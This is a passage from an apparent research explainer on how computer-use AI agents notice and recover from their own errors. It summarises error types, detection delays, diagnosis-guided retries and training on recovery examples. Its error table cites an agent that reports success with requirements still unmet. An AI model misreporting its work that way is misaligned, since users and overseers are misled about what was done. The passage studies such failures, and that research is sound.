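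GPT 5.5 noticed the error more often at 25 steps after the root cause than at 20 (21.0 per cent against 16.2), but completed the task less often (18.9 per cent against 25.5). Hu and colleagues suggest that an error's consequences become more visible over time, while the screenshot that would explain it drops out of the prompt, which held only the last 20 screenshots. The two distances also involve different sets of failures, so the change may partly reflect which errors remained in the test.

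### Does recovery differ by type of error?

Hu and colleagues classified the root causes by type, but they report noticing and recovery for all types together. Their results show which errors agents left uncorrected in the failed runs, but not whether agents recover more easily from a typing error than from a bad plan.

| Type | Share of root causes (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 36.1 | The agent counts ten award categories as nine and orders nine trophies |
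| Running out of steps or stopping too soon | 23.5 | The agent reports success with requirements still unmet |
| Execution | 19.1 | The agent types a post without first selecting the text box |
| Planning | 21.2 | The agent looks up a wage in the 2023 tax return instead of the 2024 one |

Typing and parameter errors, a subtype of execution errors, made up only 5.8 per cent of root causes. Agents may seldom make these errors, or may usually correct them. The count can't show which, because an error that an agent has undone can't be a root cause.

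According to Hu and colleagues, execution errors become visible in the next observation, whereas planning and perception errors can stay hidden for much longer. Across all types, 78.1 per cent of errors came to light at least three steps after the root cause, with a median delay of 17 steps. The distinction between execution errors and the other types makes sense for the unselected text box, which was still empty on the next screen, but it fits another of their execution errors badly. An agent was supposed to create five events in a shared web calendar but created them in the computer's own calendar instead. Every click went where the agent intended, and every event appeared on the screen. If the agent thought this was the right calendar, its error was a mistake, and the next observation would have looked correct.

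Visible evidence didn't guarantee a correction either. The agent that had failed to select the text box saw that the box was empty, then typed the text again without selecting it. Another agent tried to enter a command that never reached the terminal. The screen showed an empty prompt, but the agent decided the command was still running and waited 96 times, until it ran out of steps. The original error may have been a slip, but the agent didn't correct it because it mistakenly explained what was on the screen.

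A direct comparison would require planting slips and mistakes in otherwise identical runs. In one copy of the date-test job, a researcher could let an agent form the right plan and then alter its edit to change the shipping file. In another, the researcher could give the agent the time-zone explanation and let it carry out the wrong fix correctly. Both copies should return equally clear messages, because otherwise the test would mainly measure the effect of the messages.

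Planting errors can show which ones a model notices only if researchers then check whether it notices them. In the running-sum experiments, models made more errors after wrong totals were planted, but the researchers measured accuracy, not whether the models noticed the wrong totals. Hu and colleagues also describe GUI-Reflection, a training collection with errors inserted into successful runs on phones. By design, a correction immediately follows each error, so the collection can be used to train a model to correct errors but not to measure how often an agent would notice one unaided.

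### Giving the agent a diagnosis

If an agent notices a mistake but has no better explanation, another reminder to be careful gives it little useful information. Qi and colleagues tested more specific help by diagnosing failed runs and turning each diagnosis into guidance for a new attempt at the same task. This improved success by 10.8 per cent on average. When they instead collected lessons from a small set of failures and applied them to new tasks, success improved by 5.7 per cent.

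The diagnoses helped even though the method found the exact critical step in only 34 per cent of runs, on average, across seven test sets. Advice may still be useful if it names the right problem but the wrong step. The guided agents also started over instead of repairing a half-finished job, which avoids the difficulty that Hu and colleagues observed in cleaning up an error's consequences. Starting over isn't an option if the agent has already sent an email or placed an order.

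Training can also make agents better at noticing errors. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples in which a model continued from a history containing an error and completed the task. They produced many of these examples by giving the model hints about the error, then removed the hints before training. The trained model noticed 35.2 per cent of the errors in the original model's failures, up from 19.9 per cent before training. Training on a similar amount of successful work from the same tasks raised the rate only to 23.6 per cent, so the recovery examples seem to have taught the model something that the successful work did not.

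Full recovery remained rare. The share of tasks the model completed after taking over rose from 0.2 to 1.9 per cent, but the model still completed none when it took over 20 or more steps after the error.
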